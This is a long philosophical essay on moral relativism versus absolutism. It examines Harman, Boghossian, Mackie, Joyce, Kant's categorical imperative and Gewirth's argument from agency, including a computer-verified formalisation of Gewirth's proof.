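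Some killers clearly have no qualms, but it is harder to know what they would think if they reasoned better. The employee learned as a child to despise outsiders, and we cannot tell from the story whether he relies on false beliefs about them, or has ever asked why a gangster's life should matter more than a bank manager's. He might answer that he just happens to care about gangsters. If so, Harman has his example of someone who rejects the ban on killing with a clear head, unless it is irrational to treat people differently just because one happens to care about some and not others. Plato, Kant and Thomas Nagel all argued that rejecting demands like this ban involves some failure of reason. Harman mentions them only to say that their arguments are unconvincing.

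He also reported that psychology was divided on the question, with Gestalt psychology and Jean Piaget's theory of child development on one side and psychoanalysis and Clark Hull's theory of learning on the other. Harman concluded that nobody had made a strong case against Assumption 2W. That seems fair, but the lack of a strong case against the assumption is not strong evidence for it. His examples make relativism plausible but don't establish it.

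Harman offered another kind of evidence in 1975, when he proposed that moralities arise from tacit bargaining. He argued that this would explain why we think it worse to harm people than to fail to help them. Everyone can agree not to harm one another, but the rich and strong would lose from a strict duty to help, so the bargain includes only a weak one. If moralities come from bargains, groups that bargained differently will accept different demands. Lomasky cites Christopher New's objection that a strong, poor man has little to gain from agreeing with a weak, rich man that neither will harm the other, since the strong man isn't in danger and could take the other's money. Lomasky adds that if people have rights against interference with their lives, these rights explain the difference between harming and not helping without any bargain.

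### Who is "everyone"?

Bea, Ben and the killer are all human, but the minds in Yudkowsky's essay include any that someone could build. An argument could persuade every human and still fail to persuade other possible minds. For example, "how would you like it if someone did that to you?" might eventually persuade all of us, because we all dislike pain and can imagine being the victim. It might not persuade a mind that doesn't feel pain or doesn't care about anyone who does.

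Suppose that every human being would accept the ban on torture after enough thought. The ban could then apply to every human being, even under Assumption 1, no matter how many other kinds of mind are possible. To show that human beings are subject to different moral demands, a relativist therefore needs evidence about human beings, such as Brandt's.

Some absolutists claim that morality applies to all rational agents, human or not. This larger claim is easier to refute. Given Assumption 1, one coherent description of a rational agent that rejects all of morality would be enough, whether or not any such agent exists. The stamp collector seems to be such an agent.

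According to a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Shaun Nichols imagines rational Martians who do not condemn torturing puppies because they lack the emotions that lead us to condemn it. The Martians are making no intellectual mistake, and we have no independent basis for calling our emotions the right ones. Nichols concludes that our condemnation is justified only relative to creatures with emotions like ours.

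Even if Nichols is right, there could still be a single morality for all human beings, provided that our emotions are similar enough. Whether that counts as absolutism depends on who "everyone" includes. Most people who ask whether torture is wrong for everyone are thinking of other human beings. They might not be very worried to learn that some possible Martian is exempt, but they would be more worried to learn that the killer is exempt.

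However, human beings may not be similar enough. Some people seem to feel almost nothing for others, so they look like human refusers. Harman's list of defects includes mental illness, which might disqualify some of them as examples. Those who accept no moral demands at all would be outside morality, like the collector, so they would not show that there are two moralities.

### Does relativism need a universal moral demand?

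If a demand applies to Ann and not to Ben, there must presumably be some reason. A critic may say that the principle that explains the difference must itself be a moral demand on both of them, which would make relativism false by Harman's own definition. Harman's example is an existentialist who believes that each person is subject only to the principles they accept. The existentialist seems committed to the moral demand that everyone live by their own principles and not be a hypocrite.

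Harman replies that the explanation does not have to be a moral principle. The demand applies to Ann and not to Ben because it is rational for her to accept it but not for him. It can be rational for them to accept different demands because they start from different intentions, desires and beliefs. In Harman's view, practical reasoning means making these fit together better while changing them as little as possible. If any demand on both of them explains the difference, it is only the demand to be rational.

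An analogy with games answers the charge that relativism is incoherent. The rules of chess apply to you when you are playing chess but not when you are playing draughts. They apply because you agreed to play chess, and that explanation is not itself a rule of chess.

But Harman's answer relies on a requirement to be rational that applies to everyone, including people who do not accept it. We call a man irrational if he believes whatever his horoscope says, even if he tells us that he has no interest in being rational. An absolutist can reasonably ask why moral demands could not also apply to people who do not accept them. Harman would say that moral demands differ because people must be able to accept them, but this repeats Assumption 1, which the absolutist doubts.

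### Relativism or error theory?

Even if both of Harman's assumptions are true, we might conclude that moral judgments are untrue. People who call torture wrong usually mean that it is wrong for anyone. Frankena thought that using moral words commits us to judging similar cases alike, whoever is involved. Harman concedes that many people may use moral words in a way that presupposes this, and his relativism implies that the presupposition is false. He thinks that anyone who discovers this can either drop moral language, as people drop racist terms when they realise what the terms presuppose, or keep the words and change how they use them, as he says Einstein did with "simultaneous" and "mass". Harman prefers to keep the words.

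J. L. Mackie reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), where he argued that ordinary moral judgments are false. He thought that people who make them claim to point to objective values, and that no such values exist. These values would have a built-in authority, so that anyone who knew of one would be drawn to pursue it, whatever else they wanted. Like Harman, Mackie relied partly on the variety of moral codes. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci, 2021) quotes his claim that different ways of life explain this variety better than the hypothesis that the codes express "perceptions, most of them seriously inadequate and badly distorted, of objective values".

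Joyce's argument in *The Myth of Morality* is even closer to Harman's. Joyce says that if someone morally ought to do something, he ought to do it whether or not it serves his desires or interests. If he morally ought to do it, he also has a reason to do it. So he must have a reason that does not depend on what he wants. Joyce thinks there are no such reasons, and he concludes that nobody is ever under a moral obligation.

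Joyce and Harman agree that moral demands come with reasons and that reasons depend on the agent's motives, at least after correct deliberation. They differ over how much of ordinary moral thought we can give up. Harman gives up the idea that moral demands apply to people regardless of what they want, so that he can keep moral demands for people who have motives to comply. Joyce thinks a demand someone could escape by not caring would not be a moral demand.

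### Boghossian's dilemma

Paul Boghossian thinks that relativism cannot be a stable position between absolutism and the rejection of morality. In *Relativism about Morality*, he starts from the usual comparison with physics. Galileo taught us to replace "it moves" with "it moves relative to a frame of reference", so a relativist should replace "it is right" with "it is right relative to" something, and Boghossian considers two candidates for what that is.

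If the relativist says that what someone ought to do is relative to their circumstances, the claim is often true but compatible with absolutism. Whether you ought to stop for a stranded motorist may depend on whether anyone else is around to help. If so, it is an absolute moral fact that everyone ought to stop in some circumstances and not in others.

A relativist who makes morality relative to moral codes avoids absolute moral facts but loses morality as well. Boghossian points out that everyone can accept that "educating girls is wrong according to the Taliban's code", even people who find the code appalling, because the statement describes what the code contains, not what anyone should do. A relativist who can say only things like this might as well be a nihilist, someone who thinks we should stop talking about right and wrong. In a lecture published by PBS Wisconsin, Boghossian concludes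 that "the real choice is between absolutism and nihilism", and he chooses absolutism.

He thinks the comparison with physics fails because a moral code is a view of what is right, whereas a frame of reference is not anyone's view of motion. If something is phlogiston according to some theory, that is only a fact about the theory, not a way of being phlogiston.

This objection is strong against relativists who talk only about what codes contain, but it is less clear that it works against Harman. *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* defines moral frameworks so that people always have strong reasons to adhere to their own. Telling Ann that an act is wrong in relation to her framework therefore also tells her that she has strong reasons not to do it, which merely describing a code would not.

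Boghossian could answer that Harman now makes moral demands depend on people's circumstances, which Boghossian allows to include the moral codes they endorse. It is presumably true of everyone that certain motives would give them certain reasons. But on Harman's view this is a truth about rationality, and there may still be no single set of moral demands on everyone. Boghossian thinks we cannot avoid absolute facts about what it is rational to believe, since even someone who argues against them is claiming that it is rational to reject them. Harman seems able to agree and remain a relativist about morality.

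Relativists who find all absolute normative facts mysterious cannot give this answer. Harman's 1978 argument did not depend on finding them mysterious. He later argued that a naturalistic outlook favours relativism, but *Naturalism, absolutism, relativism* argues that such an outlook gives relativism no support.

### What Einstein did to "simultaneous"

Harman also used the comparison with physics against error theorists. Before anyone had heard of frames of reference, people who said a cart was moving were usually responding to its motion relative to the ground. It would be implausible to call everything they said about carts false just because they thought motion was absolute. Harman thinks we should treat absolutists' moral judgments the same way, and count them true if they are correct relative to the speaker's own moral framework.

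In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Boghossian replies that this charitable interpretation still attributes a serious error to earlier speakers, because if Harman is right, they did not know what it took for their own judgments to be true. People once said that the soul leaves the body at death. We could make this true by taking it to be about the loss of consciousness, but nobody thinks we should.

Stephen Stich, in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, says he cannot tell whether Harman has found the best way to assign truth conditions to moral judgments, because Harman has not explained what the assignment is for or what would make one better than another. Harman admits that the answer may partly depend on what we call "true". Suppose Jack, a vegetarian, says that eating meat is wrong, and Jill says that it isn't. Harman and an error theorist can agree that neither has stated an absolute fact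 and that each is correct by his or her own framework. They still have to decide whether being correct in this way is enough to make a judgment true.

The choice of word matters less than whether a relative morality can serve the purposes people wanted morality to serve. Relative motion can replace absolute motion for almost every practical purpose. A relative morality can settle disputes among people who share it and give them reasons to keep their promises. But Harman says it is always a misuse of language to make a moral judgment about agents in relation to a morality they do not accept. People who wanted to say that it was wrong of the killer to shoot Ortcutt have lost something important, and Joyce would understandably say that they have lost morality.

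Dogramaci suggests a way to avoid both relativism and error theory. Each community might have its own moral concept, which correctly applies to most of the things the community applies it to. On this view, when we say that torturing a pig for pleasure is wrong, our judgment is true of everyone who does it, and a community that seems to disagree is using a different concept. But then people from very different communities might not be disagreeing when they argue about human sacrifice. And even if the suggestion shows that our moral judgments are true of the killer, it is unclear what reason he would have to care that he falls under our concept rather than another.

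### Three ways out

Absolutists can resist Harman by denying Assumption 2S and its weaker version, Assumption 2W. They would have to show that nobody can clear-headedly refuse the basic demands of morality, because reason, or the nature of action, would lead every rational agent to accept them. Kant tried to show this. If he or anyone else succeeded, absolutism could be true in Harman's strong sense, and the stamp collector would be making a mistake.

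They can also deny Assumption 1 by rejecting Harman's view of reasons. The prisoner's pain might give the collector a strong reason to refuse the stamp, even though no sound reasoning from his present motives would lead him to do so. Morality would then have authority over everyone, including people whom no argument could persuade.

The remaining option is to drop universal authority from absolutism. This also means denying Assumption 1, but because a moral demand can apply to people who have no reason to comply. *A Critique of Harman's Empiric Relativism* defends only the view that moral facts don't depend on what people think or feel, which requires no claim about the collector's reasons. Torturing the prisoner for a stamp would be wrong even if the collector had no reason not to do it.

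## What did Kant claim about all rational beings, and does his argument work?

The best-known attempt to show that reason commits everyone to morality comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argued that one moral law binds all rational beings, and that whoever breaks it acts against his or her own reason. Three years later he defended the law differently in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. If either defence succeeds, the stamp collector makes a mistake when he agrees to torture the prisoner, even though he gets the stamp. (Scholars cite Kant by the volume and page of the standard German edition, which the Prussian Academy began, so 4:421 is page 421 of volume 4.)

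### A law for every rational being

Kant thought that a law can oblige us morally only if it holds with absolute necessity. He concluded that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings, not just humans (4:389). A rational being, in his sense, has a will, which is the ability to act on one's idea of a law (4:412). A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. A woman who repays a loan because she thinks people should pay their debts acts on her idea of a law, and so would a Martian who did the same.

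Kant's claim covers only rational beings, so a mind built to reject valid arguments is not a counterexample. The stamp collector might be a counterexample, because he reasons well and acts on principles, even if they are all about stamps.

Kant claimed that the moral law holds for all rational beings, but he did not mean that they all obey it or feel it as a command. A holy will, such as God's, would by its own nature want only what the law requires, so the word "ought" would be out of place (4:414). The law would still apply to it, much as a speed limit of seventy applies to a tractor that cannot reach forty. For beings like us, whose desires can conflict with the law, it becomes a command, or imperative (4:413).

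People who disobey the moral law are not evidence against it. Kant says that honesty in friendship would be everyone's duty even if there had never been an honest friend (4:408). Harman's contented killer would be a counterexample to Kant's claim only if the killer's own reason, working properly, gave him no grounds to stop.

### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

Hypothetical imperatives depend on what a person wants, whether or not the want is good. Kant says that instructions for a doctor who wants to cure a man and for a poisoner who wants to kill him are equally good as instructions (4:415). Advice on how to be happy is also hypothetical, and it is unreliable because nobody knows for certain what would make them happy. Riches may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be a long misery (4:418).

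Kant found it easy to explain why hypothetical imperatives bind us. Anyone who really wills an end, and lets reason guide them, also wills the necessary means within their power (4:417). If the collector wants a stamp that is for sale only at an auction, he has to bid or get someone to bid for him. But he can escape the requirement by giving up the stamp (4:420). A categorical imperative leaves no such way out. (This is the kind of hold on people that Foot later denied morality has.)

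Kant concluded that nothing peculiar to human nature could support a categorical imperative. Suppose the ban on torture were based on sympathy. Human beings happen to feel sympathy, in varying amounts, but other rational beings might feel none. The ban would then apply only to those who felt it, and even for them it would amount to "don't torture people, if you care about their pain". A desire that all human beings share, such as the desire for happiness, would not help either, because a rule based on it would still be hypothetical (4:416).

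Kant says that when the will takes its rule from some object it wants, the law comes from nature rather than from the will itself (4:444). He calls this heteronomy, and he calls its opposite, in which a will is a law to itself, autonomy (4:440). Experience also cannot show us that someone acted on a categorical imperative, since even a man who keeps a promise to his great disadvantage may secretly have been afraid of disgrace (4:419).

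This reasoning works if morality must have the absolute necessity Kant describes. But many people would settle for less. If sympathy gave every human being a strong reason not to torture, these people would not much mind that the reason came from human nature.

Kant also admits that he has so far only analysed what we mean by duty, leaving open whether the concept is empty (4:421). Anyone who thinks morality is real must accept his principle (4:445), but an error theorist such as Joyce can accept most of the analysis and conclude that nobody has any duties.

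### From an unconditional requirement to a test

Kant thought he could work out what a categorical imperative would require from the mere idea of one. His argument uses the notion of a maxim, which is the principle on which a person acts. It goes roughly like this (4:402, 4:420–421):

1. A categorical imperative applies to people whatever they want.
2. So it can't tell them to pursue some object, since only people who wanted the object would then have grounds to obey.
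3. If we take every such object away from a law, all that remains is that it holds universally.
4. So a categorical imperative can require only that our maxims conform to universal law.
5. So we must act only on maxims that we can also will to become universal laws.

Philosophers call step 5 the formula of universal law. To apply it, Kant suggests imagining your maxim as a law of nature, so that people acted on it as reliably as stones fall (4:421).

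Kant's best example is a man who needs money. He knows that he won't be able to repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is to make the promise anyway (4:422). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains one way to get a contradiction from this. We imagine a world in which everyone, by a law of nature, makes false promises whenever this would get them what they want. People there would know about this law, just as we know that stones fall, so nobody would take anyone's word. The man's plan requires someone to believe his promise, but in that world nobody would. He can't consistently will both the plan and the law, so he must not act on the plan.

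Kant finds a contradiction only when the man tries to will his maxim for everybody. The maxim by itself is not contradictory, as a plan to find a married bachelor would be. Kant's objection is also not that the lie will weaken public trust. One lie probably won't, and Kant distinguishes asking whether a lie is prudent from asking whether it is right (4:402).

Other maxims fail in a different way. A rich man who never helps anybody can imagine a world in which nobody helps anyone. Kant thinks the man still can't will such a world, because he may someday need help himself (4:423).

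Kant adds that when we break a duty, we don't usually want everyone else to break it too. The man who needs the loan relies on other people to keep their promises, and he makes an exception for himself (4:424).

### Hegel's objection

G. W. F. Hegel thought this test had no content of its own. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant considers a man holding a deposit whose owner has died leaving no record of it. If everyone in his position denied having the deposit, nobody would make deposits (5:27). Hegel asked what would be contradictory about a world without deposits. He made a similar point about property and human life in *Elements of the Philosophy of Right*. We find a contradiction in theft only if we have already decided that there should be property, so we did not learn from the test that theft is wrong.

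Kantians can reply that Hegel looked for the contradiction in the wrong place. It is between the lying promiser's plan and the world he would have to will, where everyone makes such promises and no one believes them. His plan to get money depends on people believing promises, whether or not he thinks promising is a good thing.

This reply seems right about promises and deposits, but it covers only wrongs that exploit a practice. If everyone tortured strangers for stamps, the collector could still torture the prisoner and collect his fee. To condemn him, we need the argument about the rich man. The collector can't want everyone to torture people whenever it pays, because someone might pay to have him tortured, and he needs his hands, his eyes and his freedom to build his collection. So his maxim fails, even though he cares only about stamps.

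But it fails, oddly, only because of the danger to the collection and not because of the prisoner's pain, so a collector whom nobody could hurt might pass.

Harmless people can fail the test too. Suppose a woman swims at six in the morning because the pool is empty then. If everyone who liked an empty pool came at six, it would be full, and her plan would fail just as the liar's does. We can rescue her by describing her maxim more fully, as swimming at six if the pool is quiet and doing something else if it isn't. But the liar's maxim can be described in the same way, as making a false promise if people will believe it and looking for money elsewhere if they won't.

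A Kantian might answer that nobody with plans for the future could want a world in which people lie whenever they can get away with it, while a world of flexible swimmers suits everybody. This is a good answer, but it depends on what people need from one another, which we can't discover by thinking about the idea of a universal law. Hegel was wrong to think that the test could be used to justify anything, but right that it needs further assumptions about what people want or need.

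Allen Wood, who translated the *Groundwork*, also doubts how much the test can do. He says in a note that it can rule out particular maxims but cannot establish positive duties, such as a duty to keep promises, except for the duty to help others. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant derived the other fifteen ethical duties he lists from a different version of his principle. This version forbids us to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means and not also as an end (4:429).

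The humanity version condemns the collector at once, and for a better reason, because he uses the prisoner as a tool for getting a stamp. Guyer (2004), in *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, suggests that for Kant the ultimate source of value may be human freedom as an end in itself, and that we preserve it by acting on universal laws. Kant's principle has plenty of content on this reading.

But Kant would then have to prove that everyone's freedom has this value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the claim that humanity has absolute value a substantive one, which he could not derive just by analysing the concept of duty. The collector may value his own freedom only because it lets him go to auctions, and the prisoner's freedom is of no use to him.

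### A gap between steps 4 and 5

Several philosophers, including Wood, have also argued that step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. For example, the rule that everyone ought to do whatever best serves their own aims is universal, and it applies to rational beings whatever their aims are. If the collector follows this rule, he satisfies step 4, because he conforms to a universal law. But he violates step 5, because he doesn't want his rivals to follow the rule, since they would outbid him or steal his albums.

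Henry Allison discusses this objection in *On a Presumed Gap in the Derivation of the Categorical Imperative*. He thinks Kant can close the gap, but only by appealing to freedom. A free agent can step back from any desire, so merely having a desire never settles what to do. The agent also needs a justification for acting on it, and if that justification is another desire, it needs a justification too. Eventually the agent needs a justification that holds for any rational being.

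This is an improvement, but the collector seems to have such a justification. He can say that any rational being may pursue its own aims, and admit that his rivals are equally justified in pursuing theirs. Allison still has to explain why the collector must also be able to want his rivals to pursue their aims.

### From agency to freedom, and from freedom to the law

Kant needed freedom for another reason. He had said what the moral law would require if there were one, and in the last part of the *Groundwork* he tries to show that there is one. He starts from what it is to be a rational agent:

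1. Rational agents have to regard their judgments as their own work. If you thought that something else was steering your thinking, you would put the result down to an impulse and not to your reason (4:448).
2. The same is true when they decide what to do, so they can't act without regarding themselves as free.
3. If a being can't act without regarding itself as free, every law that would bind a free being binds it too (4:448).
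4. A free will is a kind of cause, and causes work by laws, so a free will can't be lawless (4:446).
5. Its law can't come from anything outside it, and Kant counts its desires as outside. So it must give itself the law (4:447).
6. A law that owes nothing to any desired object can only be the law of acting on maxims that could be universal laws.
7. So the moral law binds every rational agent.

Kant concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same" (4:447). This allows that wrongdoers are free, since someone can be under a law and break it.

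Kant suspected that he was arguing in a circle. Perhaps we think we are free only because we think we are under moral laws, and then infer that we are under moral laws because we are free (4:450). He answered that we see ourselves from two standpoints. As parts of the world we perceive, we act from desires that have natural causes. But we also find that we have reason, which goes far beyond anything the senses give us, and so we count ourselves as members of a "world of understanding" that natural causes don't control (4:452). This gives us grounds for thinking we are free that don't depend on morality. We would always follow the moral law if we belonged only to the world of understanding, but because we also belong to the world we perceive, we experience the law as an "ought" (4:454).

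The move from having to regard ourselves as free to being bound by the moral law looks suspicious. A climber lost in fog has to assume there is a way down in order to plan a route, but there may not be one. Kant answers in a footnote that he doesn't need to prove we are free. If we can't act without assuming that we are, then when deciding what to do we are in the same position as a being that is free (4:448). This is a fair answer as far as it goes, because if people could never deliberate without accepting some principle, telling them that it might be false would not help them decide anything.

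It is less clear what people have to assume when they deliberate. When the collector wonders whether to torture the prisoner for the stamp, he has to think the choice is up to him and he could refuse if he saw a good reason to, but not that a good reason could have nothing to do with stamps. Kant needs a stronger kind of freedom, the ability to act on such a reason, at step 5, where he treats desires as alien to the will. The collector might say that his desire didn't push him into anything, because he considered it calmly and made it his principle.

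Kant's later account of choice allows people to act freely on their desires. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, he says that a desire moves a free person to act only if the person incorporates it into a maxim (6:24). We therefore need a further argument that free people are also under a law that applies regardless of their desires. A Kantian can ask the stamp collector why he adopted his principle and not another. If he says that he just likes stamps, his principle may look arbitrary. But reasons have to stop somewhere, and Kant's stop at a law whose necessity he says we cannot comprehend (4:463).

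The two standpoints don't solve the problem. Kant says that the laws of the world of understanding bind us because it is the ground of the world of sense (4:453). But being the source of something doesn't confer authority over it. The collector exists because of his parents, but he doesn't have to obey them now. Kant also insists that we can't know what we are like in ourselves (4:451), so it is hard to see how he could know that our "authentic self" (4:457) is a moral one.

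The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some commentators take Kant's two worlds to be two ways of thinking about a single world. This reading is easier to believe, but we would still need a reason to follow the moral law when our desires oppose it.

### The man and the gallows

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant reverses the argument. He imagines a man who claims that he can't resist his lust when he gets the opportunity. Kant is confident that the man would control himself if he were going to be hanged on a gallows outside the house as soon as he had satisfied his lust. Now suppose the man's prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. He might not be sure what he would do, but Kant thinks he would have to admit that he could refuse, however much he loves life (5:30).

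The man believes that he could refuse because he knows that he ought to. Rudisill explains in *Kant's Moral Proof Of Freedom*, a translation of this passage with a commentary, that for Kant we must be conscious of the moral law before we can be conscious of our freedom. Freedom makes the law possible, but we discover our freedom through the law, as we discover a fire from the smoke it produces (5:4).

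Kant calls our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason" (5:31), because we can't derive it from anything we knew already, yet it forces itself on us. He says that nobody can give a deduction of the law, meaning a proof of its right to bind us, and that it doesn't need one (5:47). We couldn't prove it from experience, which shows only what people do, or from freedom, which we know about only through the law.

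Kant also uses "fact of reason" to mean the moral law and autonomy, so scholars still disagree about what the fact is. Kryluk writes in *Gallows Pole* that few of Kant's moral doctrines are as obscure or controversial as this one.

This seems clearly to be a retreat from the earlier proof. The *Groundwork* argues from freedom to the moral law, while the *Critique* argues in the opposite direction. Kant also says in the *Critique* that people have sought a deduction of the moral principle in vain (5:47).

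A defender could say that Kant lost little, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was never mainly addressing people who doubt that they have any reason to be moral. But the argument in the *Groundwork* at least began with agency, which the collector can't deny, while the one in the *Critique* begins with an awareness of duty that he may not have.

Kant could reply that every proof relies on something unproved. Carroll's story of the Tortoise shows that adding premises can't give someone the habit of inference, and perhaps the moral law is equally basic. But the collector thinks very well without accepting the moral law, whereas a mind that refused every inference could hardly think at all.

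The gallows story convincingly shows that most of us think we ought not to destroy an innocent man to save ourselves, even when we fear death. It is weaker evidence that we are free. The man in the story may think he could refuse because his parents taught him to admire people who did, and he may be wrong about himself. The story doesn't show that the stamp collector thinks as we do. He would agree to lie because he couldn't collect stamps if he were dead, and if we told him that he ought to refuse, he would see no reason to.

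### Does the law have to persuade anyone?

Kant did not expect to meet anyone like the collector. He says that even the most wicked scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were a better man when we show him examples of honesty and kindness that required great sacrifice, but his desires prevent him from becoming one (4:454). *The Metaphysics of Morals* adds that no human being entirely lacks moral feeling, and that anyone who did would be morally dead (6:400). In his book on religion, Kant says that even the worst person does not reject the moral law in rebellion (6:36).

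If this is right, the scoundrel already believes that the law holds, and it even moves him a little. He doesn't accept it in Harman's sense, because he doesn't intend to comply. Proving it to him would be pointless, since he doesn't doubt it.

Kant thought examples worked better. He mentions a letter in which the philosopher Johann Georg Sulzer asked him why moral teaching achieves so little, however convincing it is. Kant answers that teachers ruin it by adding other incentives to make it stronger. When we hear about someone who stayed honest under great temptation, with nothing to gain in this world or the next, we wish we could do the same. Even fairly young children feel this (4:411).

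People who feel nothing for others don't refute Kant, because by moral feeling he means respect for the moral law, not sympathy. He describes an honest man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but helps them because it is his duty. He thinks this man's help has a moral worth that help from someone who enjoys helping lacks (4:398). To refute Kant, we would need someone who understood morality and had no respect for it at all.

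Such a person would be hard to identify. Kant says we can't see the principles people act on, and can't be sure even of our own (4:407). If a killer swears he has never felt a pang of conscience, we can't check whether he's telling the truth. But Kant couldn't check either, and his confidence about scoundrels goes well beyond his evidence.

Kant says the moral law interests us because it binds us, not the other way around (4:461). On his view, a scoundrel who cares less about a duty is still bound by it.

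However, Kant also says that human beings can be put under an obligation because they have moral feeling (6:399). Someone who lacked it completely would apparently have no duties, just as Harman thinks that moral demands don't apply to the collector. But Harman thinks that some clear-headed criminals are in fact exempt from moral demands, while Kant thinks that every human being has enough moral feeling to be under the moral law.

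Kant's absolutism requires that every rational being would follow the moral law if nothing hindered its reason (4:449). This could be true even if some people's desires were so strong that no argument ever changed what they did, so his absolutism doesn't need an argument that would persuade everyone. The claim is still very demanding, because it implies that every wrongdoer is irrational, including those who get exactly what they want.

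But Kant still needs an argument that the claim is true of all rational beings. Human beings find the fact of reason in themselves, and he had warned against basing the law on any special feature of human nature (4:425). He would say that we are aware of the law as binding us because we are rational, not because we are human. Perhaps we are, but an error theorist would call this awareness mistaken.

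If the collector has no moral feeling, Kant could say that he isn't a rational being in the full sense, but that would only make Kant's claim true by definition. Kant could say instead that the collector's own reason contains the moral law, even though the collector can find no sign of it there. Kant would then have to explain how he knows this. Christine Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth later tried to answer that question, starting from what anyone has to accept in order to act at all.

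## Can morality be derived from what every agent must accept in acting?

The stamp collector may have no moral feeling, but he acts for purposes, as when he saves up to bid at auctions. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) thought this was enough to commit him to morality. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all agents have certain rights, or contradict himself. Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), started from people's ability to stop and think about what to do. Neither argument depends on the agent already finding the moral law in himself.

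### From a purpose to a right

Gewirth puts his argument in the first person, because it concerns what each agent has to accept from his or her own point of view. In outline:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. So my purpose is good, at least in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
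6. So every agent has a right to them.

Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each of us to respect the freedom and well-being of the people our actions affect, as well as our own. If the argument works, the collector contradicts himself when he tortures the prisoner, because he claims a right for himself and denies it to someone with the same grounds for claiming it.

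The first four steps are fairly easy to accept. Step 1 is hard to deny, since even denying it in an argument is something people do for a purpose. Gewirth means very little by "good" in step 2, so the step holds even for a smoker who lights a cigarette and wishes he didn't want it. He sees some value in the cigarette, or he wouldn't light it.

In step 3, well-being includes life, health and enough peace of mind to make plans. Some purposes require little freedom. Prisoners have written novels, and a man who wants to spend the rest of his life in a cell needs his freedom only until he is locked up. But nearly everyone needs a fair amount of freedom and well-being for nearly everything, and a person under torture can hardly pursue any purpose. Step 4 then holds for anyone who takes the means to his ends. The collector needs his eyes and hands for his stamps, and he would be horrified to lose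 them.

Step 5 is the disputed one. In the earlier steps the collector has only said what is good for him, but here he has to say what other people ought to do, because a right in Gewirth's sense is a claim on others. If he has a right to his freedom, they ought not to interfere with it.

Gewirth tries to show that the collector can't avoid claiming a right to freedom and well-being. If he denies that he has this right, then according to Gewirth he has to grant that other people may take his freedom and well-being away. But he has already accepted that he must have them, so Gewirth thinks he would be contradicting himself.

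Bernard Williams rejected this step in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The collector needs his freedom, wants others to leave him alone and will fight anyone who doesn't. Williams thinks the collector can stop there. If the collector were making rules for everyone, not forbidding interference might amount to permitting it, but he need not see himself as making such rules.

We often want people not to do something without thinking that they ought not to do it. At an auction, two collectors may both need the last stamp in a set. Each hopes the other will stop bidding, but neither has to think the other ought to stop. The nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner took this attitude to his own life. He said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down, because he is defending himself and not his rights.

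Williams's objection seems correct. When the collector says he must have his freedom, he means that he can't do without it, and when he says others may take it away, he means that they would do no wrong by taking it. These claims are compatible, just as a gazelle must escape from a lion to live, although the lion does no wrong by chasing it.

### Beyleveld's defence

Deryck Beyleveld's *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) is the fullest defence of Gewirth and addresses a long list of published objections. Beyleveld stresses that the right in step 5 is not yet a moral one. The collector claims it because of his own needs, and he doesn't have to suppose that anyone else has a reason to care about them. When he says that others ought not to interfere, he is stating what his purposes require of them, since he can hardly be committed to those purposes and neutral about whether people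 wreck them.

This makes step 5 easier to accept but step 6 harder. Gewirth reasons that the collector claims the right on the ground that he is an agent with purposes, so he must grant the same right to the prisoner, who is also an agent with purposes. But if the collector's claim states only what his own purposes require of other people, the prisoner's claim states only what the prisoner's purposes require. The collector can agree that the prisoner's purposes require him to stop and still not stop, just as a striker can agree that the goalkeeper's purposes require her to miss and still try to score.

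Beyleveld would answer that the collector has to apply his own judgement to the prisoner. If he thinks being an agent is enough to justify a right, he must think the prisoner has one. This is true, but the collector judged only that his own needs matter to him, not that needing something justifies anybody's claim to it.

Beyleveld (2011), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges that most philosophers have doubted Gewirth's claim that agents contradict themselves if they reject his principle. He argues there that people who already believe in human rights should accept the principle, and doesn't try to defend Gewirth's claim. Such people are much easier to persuade than the collector.

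### What a computer can check

Gewirth's argument is unusual in moral philosophy because a computer has checked a version of it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated it into a formal language and ran it through Isabelle, a program that checks that each step in a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Standard logic has no symbol for "ought" and can't easily represent how the meaning of "I" depends on who says it, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined a logic of obligation with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "here".

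They defined an agent as someone who acts on some purpose. A person has a right to something, in their definition, if and only if it is obligatory that nobody interferes with his or her having it. From these definitions and some premises, Isabelle verified two conclusions. The weaker one is that every agent can truly say, "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." The stronger one, which they added in April 2019, is that from every agent's standpoint, all agents have this right.

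Another program, Nitpick, confirmed that the premises are consistent by finding a small model, with two possible worlds and one individual, in which they are all true. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, report that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. They also say they are not trying to defend Gewirth's theory.

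A valid proof shows that nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion. The collector, who rejects the conclusion, only has to find a premise to reject as well. He has plenty of choice, because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add several premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If something is necessarily good for an agent, and it is possible, then it ought to be so.
- If something ought to be so, then it also ought to be possible.
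- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs cannot come about.
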